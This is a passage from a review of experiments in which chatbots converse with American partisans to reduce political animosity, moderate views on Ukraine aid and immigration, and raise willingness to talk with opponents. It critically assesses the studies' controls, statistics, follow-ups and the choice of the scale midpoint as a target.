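All three teams found that a chatbot can disagree with people without making them more hostile. The exception was the unreceptive chatbot, at least on the thermometer. The debating chatbot in the study by Zhu and colleagues did no such harm even though it was trying to win, perhaps because participants had agreed to a debate and the chatbot was not dismissive. At the end, it commented on the merits of their arguments.

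The studies also consistently show that feelings toward opponents and views on the issue can change separately. Kim and colleagues changed people's feelings but not their views. The unreceptive chatbot moderated people's views without improving their feelings toward those who disagreed.

Beyond this, the numbers are hard to compare. The agreeing opponent's d of 0.18 is relative to another political conversation and measures feelings toward a party, while the listening chatbot's 0.23 is relative to small talk and measures feelings toward a person who disagrees about one issue. Hruschka and Appel also calculated d from individual changes, which tends to make it larger. No team compared an agreeing opponent with a courteous, disagreeing one using the same baseline and the same questions about feelings.

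The results for policy attitudes seem to conflict, since counterarguments changed them in two of the studies but not in the one by Kim and colleagues. Several differences could explain this. In that study, conversations had at most four exchanges, the chatbot's messages were short, and many participants did not notice that it disagreed with them. The chatbot also had to correct stereotypes about the parties while arguing against the participant. A chatbot that only tried to change people's positions would better test whether their feelings change too.

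## When a chatbot argues people toward the middle, does animosity fall too?

A chatbot can persuade some people to moderate their positions, but this does little to improve their feelings toward opponents. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that a six-minute conversation moved Americans closer to the middle on aid to Ukraine, but they felt no warmer than a comparison group toward people with very different opinions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, changed people's positions on immigration and education, mostly without increasing their respect for the other side.

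### A chatbot with a target

A moderating chatbot is told to persuade participants toward the middle of an issue scale. Walter, an economist, tested one in December 2024 with 811 Americans recruited through Prolific. Participants chose what the next US administration should do from seven answers, ranging from stopping all support for Ukraine (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). The midpoint (4) was keeping the current level of support.

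Walter treated 4 as the unpolarized answer and excluded everyone who chose it at the start, because a moderating chatbot could not have moved them any closer to the middle. The results therefore apply only to people who started on one side or the other.

The chatbot was GPT-4o. Walter gave it each participant's answer and instructed it to bring the person to option 4, or at least from 7 to 6 or from 1 to 2. It had to ask for the participant's reasons, offer arguments from the start, and make clear that it thought the moderate position was best. Walter supplied two lists of fact-checked arguments, one for each side:

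| To people who wanted less support | To people who wanted more support |
|---|---|
| "We don't pay all that much": about 0.35% of GDP | "We pay a lot": about $175 billion since the invasion |
| A lack of political will, not aid to Ukraine, holds back spending at home | The money could go to American roads, schools and bridges |
| Russian forces have committed atrocities in the areas they occupy | Ukraine might have to give up some territory to save lives |

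### How far did views on Ukraine move?

The main outcome was the distance between a person's answer and the midpoint of the scale, so an answer of 1 or 7 had a distance of 3. The moderating chatbot reduced this distance by 0.39 points compared with a control chatbot (p < 0.001, Cohen's d of about 0.42).

| Position after the conversation | Moderating chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the middle | 32.8% | 9.1% |
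| Unchanged | 62.1% | 83.7% |
| Further from the middle | 4.6% | 6.7% |

In each group, another 0.5% switched sides but stayed equally far from the middle. Most people kept their original answer, so the average effect comes from the minority who moved.

Walter also measured the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative. It narrowed by 15% with the moderating chatbot, from 1.86 to 1.58 points, and hardly changed with the control chatbot (from 1.80 to 1.84). People can move toward the midpoint without narrowing this gap, because some liberals opposed aid and some conservatives wanted more of it. For example, a liberal who moves from 2 to 4 gets closer to the midpoint but raises the liberal average, which widens the gap.

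In the abstract, Walter claims that polarization fell by about 20 percentage points, but he never defines this number in the paper. It most likely refers to distance from the midpoint, because he uses that measure for the corresponding figure in his second experiment in an earlier version from September 2025. The average starting distance in one group of that experiment was 1.87 points. If it was similar here, a reduction of 0.39 points would mean the chatbot removed about a fifth of the average distance, which is different from changing the minds of an extra 20% of participants. Walter repeats the figure in percentage points in his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).

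Some participants may have chosen option 4 just to be agreeable, since the chatbot had spent six minutes recommending it. Walter doubts this explanation because the effect is more than three times the typical effect of trying to please researchers. His better evidence is that he still found an effect a month later, in a survey designed to look unrelated.

### A control chatbot that took the participant's side

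Walter describes the control chatbot as neutral, but he instructed it to confirm people's existing views and leave them with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". It gave them facts that supported their opinion and avoided questions that might make them doubt it. For example, it would have given someone who wanted to stop all aid to Ukraine reasons to stop it.

If the control chatbot made people more extreme, the 0.39 points would overstate how much the moderating chatbot moderated them. There is little sign that it did. In the control group, the gap between liberals and conservatives barely changed, and slightly more people moved toward the middle than away from it. However, people who had already chosen 1 or 7 could have become more extreme without it showing in their answers, because the scale went no further.

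The control chatbot may also have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Because Walter excluded everyone who chose 4 at the start, the remaining participants would probably drift slightly toward the middle even without a chatbot, through the same regression to the mean that complicated the Reddit study. The control chatbot praised people's first answers, which makes people more likely to repeat those answers and would suppress this drift in the control group.

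This could explain part of the effect but probably not most of it. For it to explain the whole effect, about a third of people would have to become more moderate without any persuasion.

The choice of control matters more for participants' ratings of the chatbots. They enjoyed the moderating chatbot less, trusted it less and felt that it addressed their concerns less well than the control chatbot, which told them they were right.

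### Did people like their opponents more?

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their feelings toward people with a very different opinion on Ukraine. They also rated how far such people shared their moral values and how well they could understand someone with an entirely different opinion. After the conversation, the two groups did not differ significantly in feelings or perceived moral similarity, but those who had talked with the moderating chatbot reported more understanding. Walter concludes that the greater understanding did not improve feelings.

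The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because Walter compared the groups' scores after the conversation, and they already differed somewhat beforehand:

| Average before the conversation | Moderating chatbot | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings toward opponents | 51.4 | 54.1 |
| Shared moral values | 47.1 | 49.2 |
| Understanding | 70.2 | 67.8 |

None of these starting differences is statistically significant, but they are large enough to affect the comparison. The moderating group started 2.5 points higher on understanding, so some or all of its later advantage may have existed before anyone talked to a chatbot. It also started 2.7 points lower on feelings, so similar ratings afterwards could hide a small improvement. Comparing how much each person's ratings changed would avoid both problems.

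The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on feelings. By a rough calculation, the groups had to differ by more than three degrees for the result to be significant. The share of people who became more moderate was about 24 percentage points higher with the moderating chatbot. If each of these extra people had warmed toward opponents by six degrees, the group's average would have risen by only 1.4 degrees. The result does make a large gain in warmth unlikely.

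### Chatbot, paid human or plain text

Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, compared a moderating chatbot with two alternatives. Participants rated the statement that the United States should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year, from 1 (agree completely) to 7 (disagree completely). The midpoint was "In between", and Walter again excluded people who chose it at the start. The others took part in one of three activities:

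- They talked with GPT-4o, which had instructions to moderate their views and a list of ten arguments, five for each side.
- They talked with a participant from the other side, who could earn $1 for changing their opinion. These persuaders had instructions to move their partner toward the middle without lying or revealing this goal. They could use the same ten arguments or their own.
- They read the list of arguments.

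The table shows how each group's average answers changed. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| | Distance from midpoint | Feelings toward opponents | Shared moral values | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (287 people) | −0.14* | +2.5 | +2.9* | −2.7 |
| Human persuader (283) | −0.10 | −2.7 | −2.6 | −4.6* |
| Text (277) | −0.24* | +0.7 | +0.6 | −3.8* |

Walter writes that all three reduced polarization, but the change with human persuaders was not significant in his main analysis (p = 0.143). A chart in the appendix gives p = 0.039 for the same 283 people, and he does not explain the discrepancy.

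The text produced the largest change, although the three groups' final distances from the midpoint did not differ significantly. There is no sign that the chatbot persuaded people better than a page of text, even though it could tailor its arguments and respond to objections. But people enjoyed the chatbot more than either alternative and felt that it addressed their individual concerns better.

Walter suggests that the chatbot argued too much. Its conversations contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in conversations between humans. People who heard more arguments from the chatbot became less moderate on average, but this could be because the chatbot kept adding arguments when someone resisted.

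He also attributes persuasion to learning and trust, but his results on learning conflict. In one analysis, people who reported learning more moved further toward the middle, while in another they ended up further from it, by almost exactly the same amount. The survey measured learning by asking participants how much of the information they already knew, so one analysis may have failed to reverse the answers.

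### No group without persuasion

Every group in the second experiment encountered arguments meant to moderate its views, so the results can show how the three methods compare but not how far people would have moved without any of them. Because the experiment again excluded people at the midpoint, some drift toward the middle was likely even without the arguments.

The human persuaders moved 0.12 points closer to the middle, nearly as much as the 0.14 points for people who talked with the chatbot, although nobody was assigned to persuade them. They did see the list of arguments and talk to an opponent, so their change doesn't measure drift alone. But it shows how easily a small change can occur, which makes the chatbot's result less impressive.

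The gain in perceived moral similarity is also uncertain. It is one of 18 changes Walter tested across six questions and three groups, so it may be a false positive. It was also not significantly larger than the change in the group that read the text.

The chatbot did significantly better than human persuaders on feelings and moral similarity, but the human group started out warmer, rating opponents at 56.8 before the conversation, compared with 47.8 in the chatbot group. Walter had to tell the human group in advance that they would talk with another person, and he thinks this raised their ratings. After the conversation their ratings had fallen to about 54, still above the chatbot group's 50. The human conversations may therefore have done no harm beyond ending this early boost.

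Walter also used a dictator game to test whether people treated opponents more generously. Each participant decided how much of a $1 bonus to give to someone from the other side of the immigration debate. Every group gave 20 to 25 cents on average, with no significant differences. Walter takes this to mean that none of the treatments affected behaviour, but there was no untreated group, so all three might have increased giving by similar amounts. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 7.5 cents, a third of the average gift.

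### Four ways to change a mind

Argyle and colleagues included groups that received no political arguments. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on education with 1,819. The second concerned how far schools should keep teachers' social and political views out of the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial position in one of four ways:

| Tactic | What participants received |
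|---|---|
| Generic message | One persuasive text, written without information about the reader |
| Microtargeted message | One text tailored to the reader's age, religion, job, party and other characteristics |
| Direct persuasion | A six-turn conversation in which the chatbot presented arguments |
| Motivational interview | A six-turn conversation in which the chatbot asked questions and added no arguments of its own |

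The motivational interview comes from counselling, where it helps people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read a message or had a conversation about board games.

The tactics did not become more effective from the top of the table to the bottom, although the researchers had expected them to. All four shifted policy attitudes on education, and all except the motivational interview did so on immigration. The shifts averaged about 2.5 to 4 percent of the largest possible change. Neither tailoring the message nor using conversation clearly helped. The result for conversation fits Walter's finding that a chatbot did no better than a text. The motivational interview was often the weakest tactic.

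Participants also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. This effect was about as large as the change in attitudes.

GPT-4 argued for the opposite side here, not for the middle. This usually moderates people who start on one side, because a small shift toward the other side also brings them closer to the middle. But more than a quarter of participants began with neutral views, so its arguments pushed them away from the middle and, if successful, would have made them more polarized by Walter's measure.

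The researchers then measured democratic reciprocity with four questions from their earlier work on the rephrasing assistant. On immigration, none of the tactics significantly increased it. On education, the two single messages had no significant effect, but both kinds of conversation increased reciprocity.

Argyle and colleagues suggest that the education conversations increased respect for opponents because the chatbot often argued for tolerance of diverse views. If so, the increase would not be due to participants agreeing more with their opponents about schools.

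### Views and respect can change separately

The rephrasing experiment in 2023 had the opposite result. People showed more democratic reciprocity after a conversation with the assistant, but their views on gun laws moved no more than in the control group. Together, the two studies show that respect for opponents and agreement with them can each increase without the other.

The comparison is unusually direct because the same team measured reciprocity in much the same way in both experiments. But the topics and models differed, so it does not prove that polite wording works better than persuasion. Probably the most important difference is that people in the earlier experiment talked with a human who disagreed with them, while in the later one GPT-4 presented arguments without saying which groups supported them. Someone could therefore accept an argument for admitting more immigrants without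 learning anything about the people who usually make it.

The human persuaders in Walter's study became slightly more moderate on immigration, but their warmth toward opponents still fell by 2.9 degrees and their understanding of them by 6.3 points. They also came to see the issue as more important. Some of the drop in warmth may again be an early boost wearing off, since they too knew that they would talk with another person.

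This may be partly because the changes in opinion were small. A person who moves from 7 to 6 on Ukraine still disagrees with someone at 2 and has no new reason to think that person honest or kind. Larger changes might affect feelings more, but these brief treatments produced too few of them to tell.

### Why the middle is not a neutral target

The midpoint is a convenient target because a chatbot that aims for it argues against both sides, so it does not obviously favour a party, and researchers can measure its success with a single number. In the September version of his paper, Walter calls the choice debatable. He justifies it by people's general preference for the status quo and by the popularity of option 4, which would have been the most common answer if he had not excluded it. In the December version, he describes the centre of the scale as a "natural, neutral reference point".

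But the position at the midpoint depends on how researchers word the question. In the Ukraine experiment, the midpoint was the current level of aid, so if Congress had doubled the aid, the same "moderate" answer would have meant twice as much money.

In the immigration experiment, the midpoint of Walter's scale did not even represent the status quo. Someone who wants immigration to stay at its current level should disagree with reducing it, which puts them on the pro-immigration side. If he had asked about increasing immigration, the same person would also have disagreed and been placed on the anti-immigration side. The chatbot would then have tried to move them in the opposite political direction, although their opinion was the same.

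The arguments about Ukraine were not neutral either. The chatbot told some people that the United States pays little and others that it pays a lot. Both claims can be defended, but someone who heard both could make a better-informed decision than someone who heard only the one chosen to move them. Some of the arguments given to people who wanted more aid, such as that the money could be spent on American roads, are reasons to cut aid. Anyone fully convinced by them should have ended up below the midpoint, option 4, which was the target only because the chatbot was instructed to aim for it.

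A chatbot can argue against a conspiracy theory with evidence that the theory is false, but Walter acknowledges that political opinions also depend on values. Hruschka and Appel argue that reducing polarization makes no sense when one side holds racist or sexist positions, and they limited their own experiments to other kinds of disagreement.

Someone could also use this method to argue people toward an extreme position by replacing option 4 with option 7 in the instructions and supplying different arguments. Walter warns that political parties or foreign governments could use such chatbots to manipulate people, and GPT-4 had already moved opinions in both directions in experiments by Argyle and colleagues.

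A chatbot can also moderate people's views without arguing for a particular answer. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper on two experiments with 5,000 participants in total, tested an AI that used Socratic dialogue to prompt people to put supporting arguments into words. The dialogue moderated extreme positions on mental health-based gun regulation more than reflective writing or an AI that only corrected grammar did. This approach leaves people freer to decide what to conclude, although the study's measure of success is still movement toward the middle.

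## Do partisans become more willing to talk with the other side?

Partisans are more willing to talk with a chatbot that speaks for the other party than with a real opponent. A short chat with such a chatbot also makes them slightly more willing to talk with a person afterwards. Lira Luttges and colleagues tested each effect in a separate experiment, and participants in both had to carry out the choice they made.

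Conversations can reduce animosity only if partisans are willing to have them. In one study, liberals and conservatives gave up money to avoid hearing each other's opinions. In another, people overestimated how unpleasant it would be to hear opposing views.

### Three minutes with an opponent, or thinking about death

To measure this reluctance, the researchers had 608 Democrats and Republicans choose repeatedly between having a three-minute text conversation about immigration and writing about their own death for a certain number of minutes. The conversation partner was a live participant from the other party for 300 participants and an out-party chatbot for the other 308.

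The time for thinking about death started at ten minutes and changed after every choice. If a participant picked the conversation, the next offer was a shorter reflection, which made the reflection more attractive. If they picked the reflection, the next offer was longer. The changes shrank from five minutes to 15 seconds, so the offers closed in on the point where the participant found both activities equally bad. Here is how this might go for Dana, an invented Democrat whose partner is a Republican:

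| Choice | Minutes of reflection offered | Dana picks | Change in the next offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Conversation | −5 |
| 2 | 5 | Reflection | +2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | Conversation | −1.25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Reflection | +0.625 |
| 5 | 6.875 | Conversation | −0.25 |
| 6 | 6.625 | Reflection | +0.25 |
| 7 | 6.875 | Conversation | None |

Dana's result is the average of the last two offers at which she switched, or 6.75 minutes. For her, three minutes with a Republican are as unpleasant as 6.75 minutes of thinking about death. (The main text of the preprint describes the changes the other way round, but the offers would then move away from the balance point.)

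On average, participants treated three minutes with a human opponent as equal to 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for the chatbot (d = 0.34). The difference was significant in both parties.

The 9.65 minutes is a mean pulled up by a minority with very high values, although Lira Luttges and colleagues attribute it to the "typical participant". The medians were almost the same, at 3.38 minutes for a human and 3.00 for the chatbot. If the changes shrank only when a participant switched, as is usual in this method, someone who always refused the conversation would have reached 65 minutes by the twelfth and last choice. By a rough calculation, seven or eight more such people per hundred in the human group would be enough to produce the whole difference between the means.

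Most people found talking to the chatbot only slightly less unpleasant than talking to a human opponent. But the chatbot made a large difference to a small group who would do almost anything to avoid a human opponent, which is still useful if other programmes fail to reach them.

The experiment doesn't show that people were avoiding opponents in particular, because some may dislike chatting live with any stranger. Offering other participants a choice between a human and a chatbot, both from their own party, would have separated the two kinds of reluctance.

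Participants who picked the conversation in their final choice then had it. The researchers found no insults or profanity aimed at a partner in any of the conversations between humans. In one conversation, a Democrat and a Republican agreed that illegal immigration should fall. The Democrat wanted local police to handle deportations instead of federal agents, and the Republican was willing to support this if the law allowed it. However, the most reluctant participants had chosen to think about death instead, so these conversations show only how the more willing people behaved.

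*Conversational Agents Powered by Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Understanding* (Kim, Dennis and Smith, 2025) found that, among participants who were uneasy about talking with opponents, those who talked with an AI were more satisfied than those who read an article. They also said they were more willing to take part and to learn about opposing views. These are survey answers, and the comparison with an article doesn't show whether an AI is better than a person.

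### From a chatbot to a real opponent

People who find chatbots easier to talk to than political opponents might keep talking to chatbots instead. Another experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can prepare them for a human conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 572 Democrats and 497 Republicans to chat for five minutes with either an out-party chatbot about immigration or the cats-and-dogs chatbot. Participants then chose between talking with a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes.

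The conversation was the choice of 67% of people who had talked with the out-party chatbot and 61% of the control group. The researchers report this as an odds ratio of 1.33. Odds compare the people who chose the conversation with those who did not:

- out-party chatbot: 67 / 33 ≈ 2.0
- control: 61 / 39 ≈ 1.6

Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.3, and the researchers' model, which adjusts for party and strength of partisanship, gives 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 1.71, which corresponds to a gain of about 1 to 12 percentage points. At six points, the chatbot changed the choice of roughly one person in 17.

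The experiment adds some evidence about Republicans, whom the controlled experiments on warmth did not include. The odds ratio was 1.55 for Republicans, which was statistically significant, and 1.17 for Democrats, which was not. The difference between the parties could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the chatbot works better for Republicans.

The main analysis leaves out people who took part before the researchers filed their final plan. An appendix table that seems to include them shows a slightly stronger link between the out-party chatbot and choosing the conversation, so the exclusion doesn't seem to explain the result. The evidence is still modest (p = 0.025).

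### What a real choice shows

In a survey, people can say they are open to talking with opponents without having to do it. They may exaggerate because openness sounds admirable or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. Here, anyone who chose the conversation had to spend three minutes with an opponent, so participants who wanted to avoid that had a good reason to be honest. Economists call such a choice incentive-compatible, because people do best by choosing what they really prefer.

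This makes the six-point difference stronger evidence than a similar difference in survey answers, but other explanations remain possible. As in the longitudinal study, the out-party chatbot had friendlier instructions than the argumentative cats-and-dogs chatbot. In the researchers' audit, it scored about half a point higher on both friendliness and empathy. Some people in the control group may simply have been tired of arguing. A control chatbot that chatted pleasantly about pets would test whether any friendly conversation makes people more willing to have another.

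The percentages also depend heavily on the alternative. Most of the control group chose to talk with an opponent, but this may only mean that they did not want to think about dying. Outside a study, the alternative is usually more pleasant, such as watching television or talking with a friend, so people who chose the conversation in the study may still never start one with an opponent.

Participants were already taking a paid survey, and the researchers supplied a partner for a short, anonymous conversation, so nobody had to find an opponent or risk a quarrel with a colleague. Because the researchers did not test whether participants talked more with opponents in the following weeks, it is unknown whether the greater willingness lasted beyond the survey.

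The people with the most animosity may be the hardest to recruit. In *Breaking the Bubble*, a field experiment in Brazil, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) paid people generously to have contact with political opponents. They found that the most hostile partisans avoided such contact, which they describe as a segregation trap. A chatbot might help, since some people in the first experiment strongly preferred it to a human, but only if hostile partisans would use it without being paid.

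### Did people enjoy being surprised?

Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with participants. They asked participants how willing they were to discuss politics in future with the group the chatbot represented. They also asked how satisfied participants were with the conversation, which matters because people are unlikely to return to a chatbot they don't enjoy. The table shows differences, on five-point scales, from people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them. All the differences are significant.

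| Chatbot | Satisfaction | Willingness to talk again |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opponent | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Disagreeing co-partisan | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Disagreeing opponent | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Participants found both surprising conversations, with the agreeing opponent and the disagreeing co-partisan, less satisfying than the one with an agreeing co-partisan. Kim and colleagues see this as a practical problem because the conversations that reduce polarization are not the ones people like best.

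But satisfaction depended more on agreement than on surprise. Although the disagreeing opponent behaved as people expected, they found it much less satisfying than the agreeing opponent. The agreeing opponent came fairly close to the agreeing co-partisan in satisfaction, and it also warmed people most toward the other party. This chatbot therefore involves less of a trade-off between effectiveness and enjoyment than the disagreeing co-partisan does.

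The results on willingness are harder to interpret because the groups answered about different people. Democrats who talked with a co-partisan chatbot rated their willingness to talk with Democrats, while those who talked with an opposing one rated their willingness to talk with Republicans. Most people would probably prefer to talk with their own side even without using a chatbot. The researchers measured willingness only after the conversation, so they can't subtract this preference. The −0.63 and −0.82 therefore don't show that the chatbots made people less willing to talk with opponents.

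Comparing chatbots from the same party is fairer. People were 0.23 points less willing to talk with their own side when its chatbot had disagreed with them than when it had agreed. They were about 0.19 points more willing to talk with the other side when its chatbot had agreed with them than when it had disagreed. Even this comparison can't show whether people became more willing than they were at the start after talking with either of the other side's chatbots.

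### Less pleasant, but not worse discussions

Kim and colleagues also measured discussion quality from what participants wrote, using an index of seven features, such as how long and detailed the messages were, how closely participants responded to the chatbot, and whether the messages contained questions, thanks or toxic language. The gun experiment instead measured conversation quality using participants' own ratings.

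The index was highest for people who talked with the disagreeing opponent, one of the least satisfying chatbots. Compared with the agreeing co-partisan, it was slightly higher with the agreeing opponent and about the same with the disagreeing co-partisan.

The total combines changes in opposite directions. With the disagreeing opponent, participants wrote more elaborate and more responsive messages, each by about half a standard deviation, but used less positive language. The disagreeing co-partisan increased elaboration and responsiveness by less, and other features cancelled out these increases in the total. Toxicity was below 5% in every group and did not differ significantly between groups. People seem to put more effort into answering a chatbot that disagrees with them, even though they enjoy it less.

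A higher score doesn't necessarily mean people were more open-minded, because someone who writes a long, relevant reply may be trying to defeat the other side's argument rather than considering it.

### Who would trust such a chatbot?

The two surprising chatbots, the co-partisan that disagreed and the opponent that agreed, also reduced people's trust in AI. In an exploratory analysis, people trusted AI less after talking with either of these or with the disagreeing opponent than after talking with the agreeing co-partisan. The drop was nearly twice as large for the surprising chatbots as for the disagreeing opponent. Kim and colleagues suggest that people lose trust when a chatbot's opinions don't match its supposed party.

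Outside a study, people might also hear from politicians or the news that a chatbot is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested the effect of such warnings on 2,144 Americans. All of them held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that every job taken by an immigrant is one less for a citizen. After seeing one of four screens, they discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without deceiving them:

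- The control group saw a blank screen.
- A second group read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a direction.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views.
- A fourth group read a similar warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each also saw a photo of him with a politician from the other party.

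In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning made the drop 23% smaller. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the general one, so people were reacting to the supposed party bias and not just to being told that AI makes mistakes.

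Most of the correction remained even after the strongest warning, but among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 22.1% gave it up entirely, compared with 34.4% in the control group. The warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20) and slightly reduced their general trust in AI (d = −0.10).

After the strongest warning, participants wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. A similar warning might therefore turn a chat meant to help someone understand the other side into an argument. However, participants in this study knew they were talking with ChatGPT, not with a chatbot that represented a party.

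DiGiuseppe and Robison did not measure whether the conversations or the warnings changed partisan animosity. They used participants' existing hostility toward the other party only to check whether it altered the warnings' effect on persuasion, and found no significant difference. The 28% therefore can't be applied to the gains in warmth in other experiments.

A warning would probably harm a moderating chatbot like Walter's most, which also works by persuasion. An out-party chatbot openly speaks for the other side, so its users already expect it to favour that side. They might still doubt that it represents the other party honestly, especially if they think the company behind it has political motives. Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

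## How long do the effects last?

Most of the warmth people gain toward opponents from talking with an out-party chatbot fades within a week. None of the AI experiments with a longer follow-up found lasting warmth. Changes in opinion on issues may last longer, since people who had talked with Walter's moderating chatbot were still closer to the middle on aid to Ukraine about a month later.

### What the follow-up surveys found

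The table lists the follow-ups in order of delay.

| Experiment | Delay | People who returned | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, longitudinal study | 1 week | 924 of 1,104 (84%) | Out-party warmth | 1.03 degrees above the control group, not significant (9.75 right after the conversation) |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, three-group experiment | 1 week | 543 of 679 (80%) | Out-party warmth | d = 0.15, not significant (about 0.6 right after) |
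| Zhu and colleagues | 2 weeks | 350 of 527 (66%) | Gap in feelings toward people who agree and disagree on an issue | Reduction gone, but measured on a new issue |
| Kim and colleagues | At least 4 weeks | 1,627 of 1,983 (82%) | Warmth, perceived positions of the parties, own position | All effects gone except one |
| Walter, Ukraine experiment | 29 days on average | 70% of 811 | Own position on aid to Ukraine | Still closer to the middle than the control group |
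| Argyle and colleagues, rephrasing assistant | Almost 3 months | Not given in the main text | Effects of the assistant | No evidence that they lasted |

The benefits of the rephrasing assistant were gone when participants were surveyed almost three months later, but they may have lasted ten weeks or disappeared the next day. The effect of Santoro and Broockman's video calls on warmth was also gone after about three months, and it too may have ended at any time before then.

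Only one effect lasted in the study by Kim and colleagues. People who had talked with a disagreeing co-partisan still placed their own party 3.89 points further from themselves than the comparison group did, down from 5.36 points right after the conversation. They were no warmer toward the other party.

An effect that is no longer statistically significant may not be zero. The agreeing opponent initially raised out-party warmth by only 4.27 degrees. If one degree of that had remained, an experiment of this size would probably not have detected it.

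Zhu and colleagues invited people back after two weeks for a second conversation. By then, the gap in feelings had widened again. However, the second conversation was about a new issue, such as expanding the Supreme Court, so participants were rating different opponents. Someone who had argued about voting by mail in the first session might still have felt warmer toward opponents on that issue. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell, but any such improvement did not spread to opponents on other issues. Political intolerance, which had also fallen during the first session, was back at its old level when the second began.

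### Why two tests of the same ratings disagree

Lira Luttges and colleagues analysed the one-week ratings from their longitudinal study in two ways. Their preregistered main test compared the average warmth of the two groups, adjusting for each person's warmth before the conversation. By this test, about a tenth of the original effect remained, and even that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 2.47 degrees, so probably no more than about a quarter of the effect remained.

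The other test replaced each rating with its rank among all participants. The group that had talked with the Republican chatbot ranked 2.36 percentile points higher, a significant difference (p = 0.009). That is about 21% of the effect measured the same way right after the conversation.

The tests give different results because many of these Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero. Suppose 30 out of 100 people give a rating of 0, another 15 give ratings from 1 to 5, and the rest are spread out above that. A six-degree gain from 0 to 6 moves someone up about 30 places, while the same gain from 60 to 66 may move them up only two or three.

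The rank test therefore gives the most weight to small movements at the bottom of the scale. A comparison of averages counts every degree equally, and large swings by a few people can hide a small change shared by many. Both results could be correct, since a few more people may have moved slightly off the bottom of the scale without raising the group's average by much.

Lira Luttges and colleagues prefer the rank test because the bunched ratings violate the main test's assumptions. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because comparing averages works reasonably well with 924 people even when the ratings don't follow a bell curve. They had also preregistered a simpler rank test, and added the adjustment for earlier ratings after seeing how the answers bunched. But they applied the new method to their other comparisons of warmth too, and none of those conclusions changed.

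An exploratory analysis combined this follow-up with the one from the three-group experiment. Among the 1,467 people in both, those who had talked with the Republican chatbot were still slightly warmer a week later (d = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.23).

This estimate is probably too high. Participants in the three-group experiment did not rate Republicans before the conversation, so the combined analysis could not adjust for earlier ratings. In the longitudinal study, that adjustment reduces the effect from d = 0.11 to d = 0.05. The treatment group's returning members must have been slightly warmer toward Republicans before the conversation, and the combined estimate counts some of that initial difference as an effect of the chatbot.

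### Do strong partisans stay warmer?

According to the preprint's abstract, the warmth that remains after a week is concentrated among the most extreme partisans. This would be good news, since they are the most important people to reach. In the combined analysis, the effect was d = 0.26 among the more extreme half of participants, which implies almost no effect among the other half. The pattern appeared in both follow-ups.

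But a significant effect in one half does not show that the halves differ. The longitudinal study's preregistered direct test of whether the effect grew with partisan strength was not significant (p = 0.11). In the combined analysis, the same kind of test was borderline (p = 0.07 for ratings and 0.05 for ranks).

Stronger partisans also rated Republicans more coldly, so more of their ratings were probably near zero, where small changes affect a rank test most. In the experiment on willingness to talk with a real opponent, the chatbot's estimated effect was smaller for strong partisans than for others (an odds ratio of 1.19, compared with 1.51), although this difference could easily be due to chance.

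The comparison also covers a narrow range of people. Everyone in the two follow-ups was a Democrat, and the longitudinal study excluded anyone below 30 on a 100-point scale of partisan strength. The average score was about 80, so even the "less extreme" half included many committed partisans. This evidence doesn't establish that strong partisans stay warmer, but the idea is worth testing in a new experiment.

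### Disguised surveys and missing participants

People who recognize a follow-up survey may try to repeat their earlier answers or give the answers researchers seem to want, and either would make an effect look more durable than it is. Walter therefore used an obfuscated follow-up, a survey that looks unrelated to the original experiment. He sent the invitations from an account with a different researcher name, changed the layout and colours, and placed the question about Ukraine among unrelated ones. Kim and colleagues also presented their follow-up as an unrelated study.

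Recognizing the question would normally help preserve an effect, so disguising it makes it more convincing that Walter's effect lasted. Some participants may still have recognized the question, because he used the same seven answers as before. Recognition is less of a concern in the studies where warmth faded, because it can't explain why the effect disappeared.

Follow-up studies also lose participants between surveys, which is called attrition. This can bias a comparison if the treatment affects who stays. For example, a moderating chatbot might annoy the users it fails to persuade, who then ignore the next invitation.

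Each team checked for this in a different way:

- In the longitudinal study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, 82% of the Republican-chatbot group and 85% of the control group returned, a difference that could be due to chance. People who didn't return were younger and had been slightly warmer toward Republicans. When the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, the effect hardly changed (1.10 degrees instead of 1.03).
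- Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in return rates between their four groups, and no sign that people of a particular party, race, sex or level of education were more likely to leave.
- Walter recalculated the immediate effect using only people who later returned. It was almost the same as in the full sample, so the returning participants had not been unusually easy to persuade.
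- Zhu and colleagues lost a third of their participants, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out.

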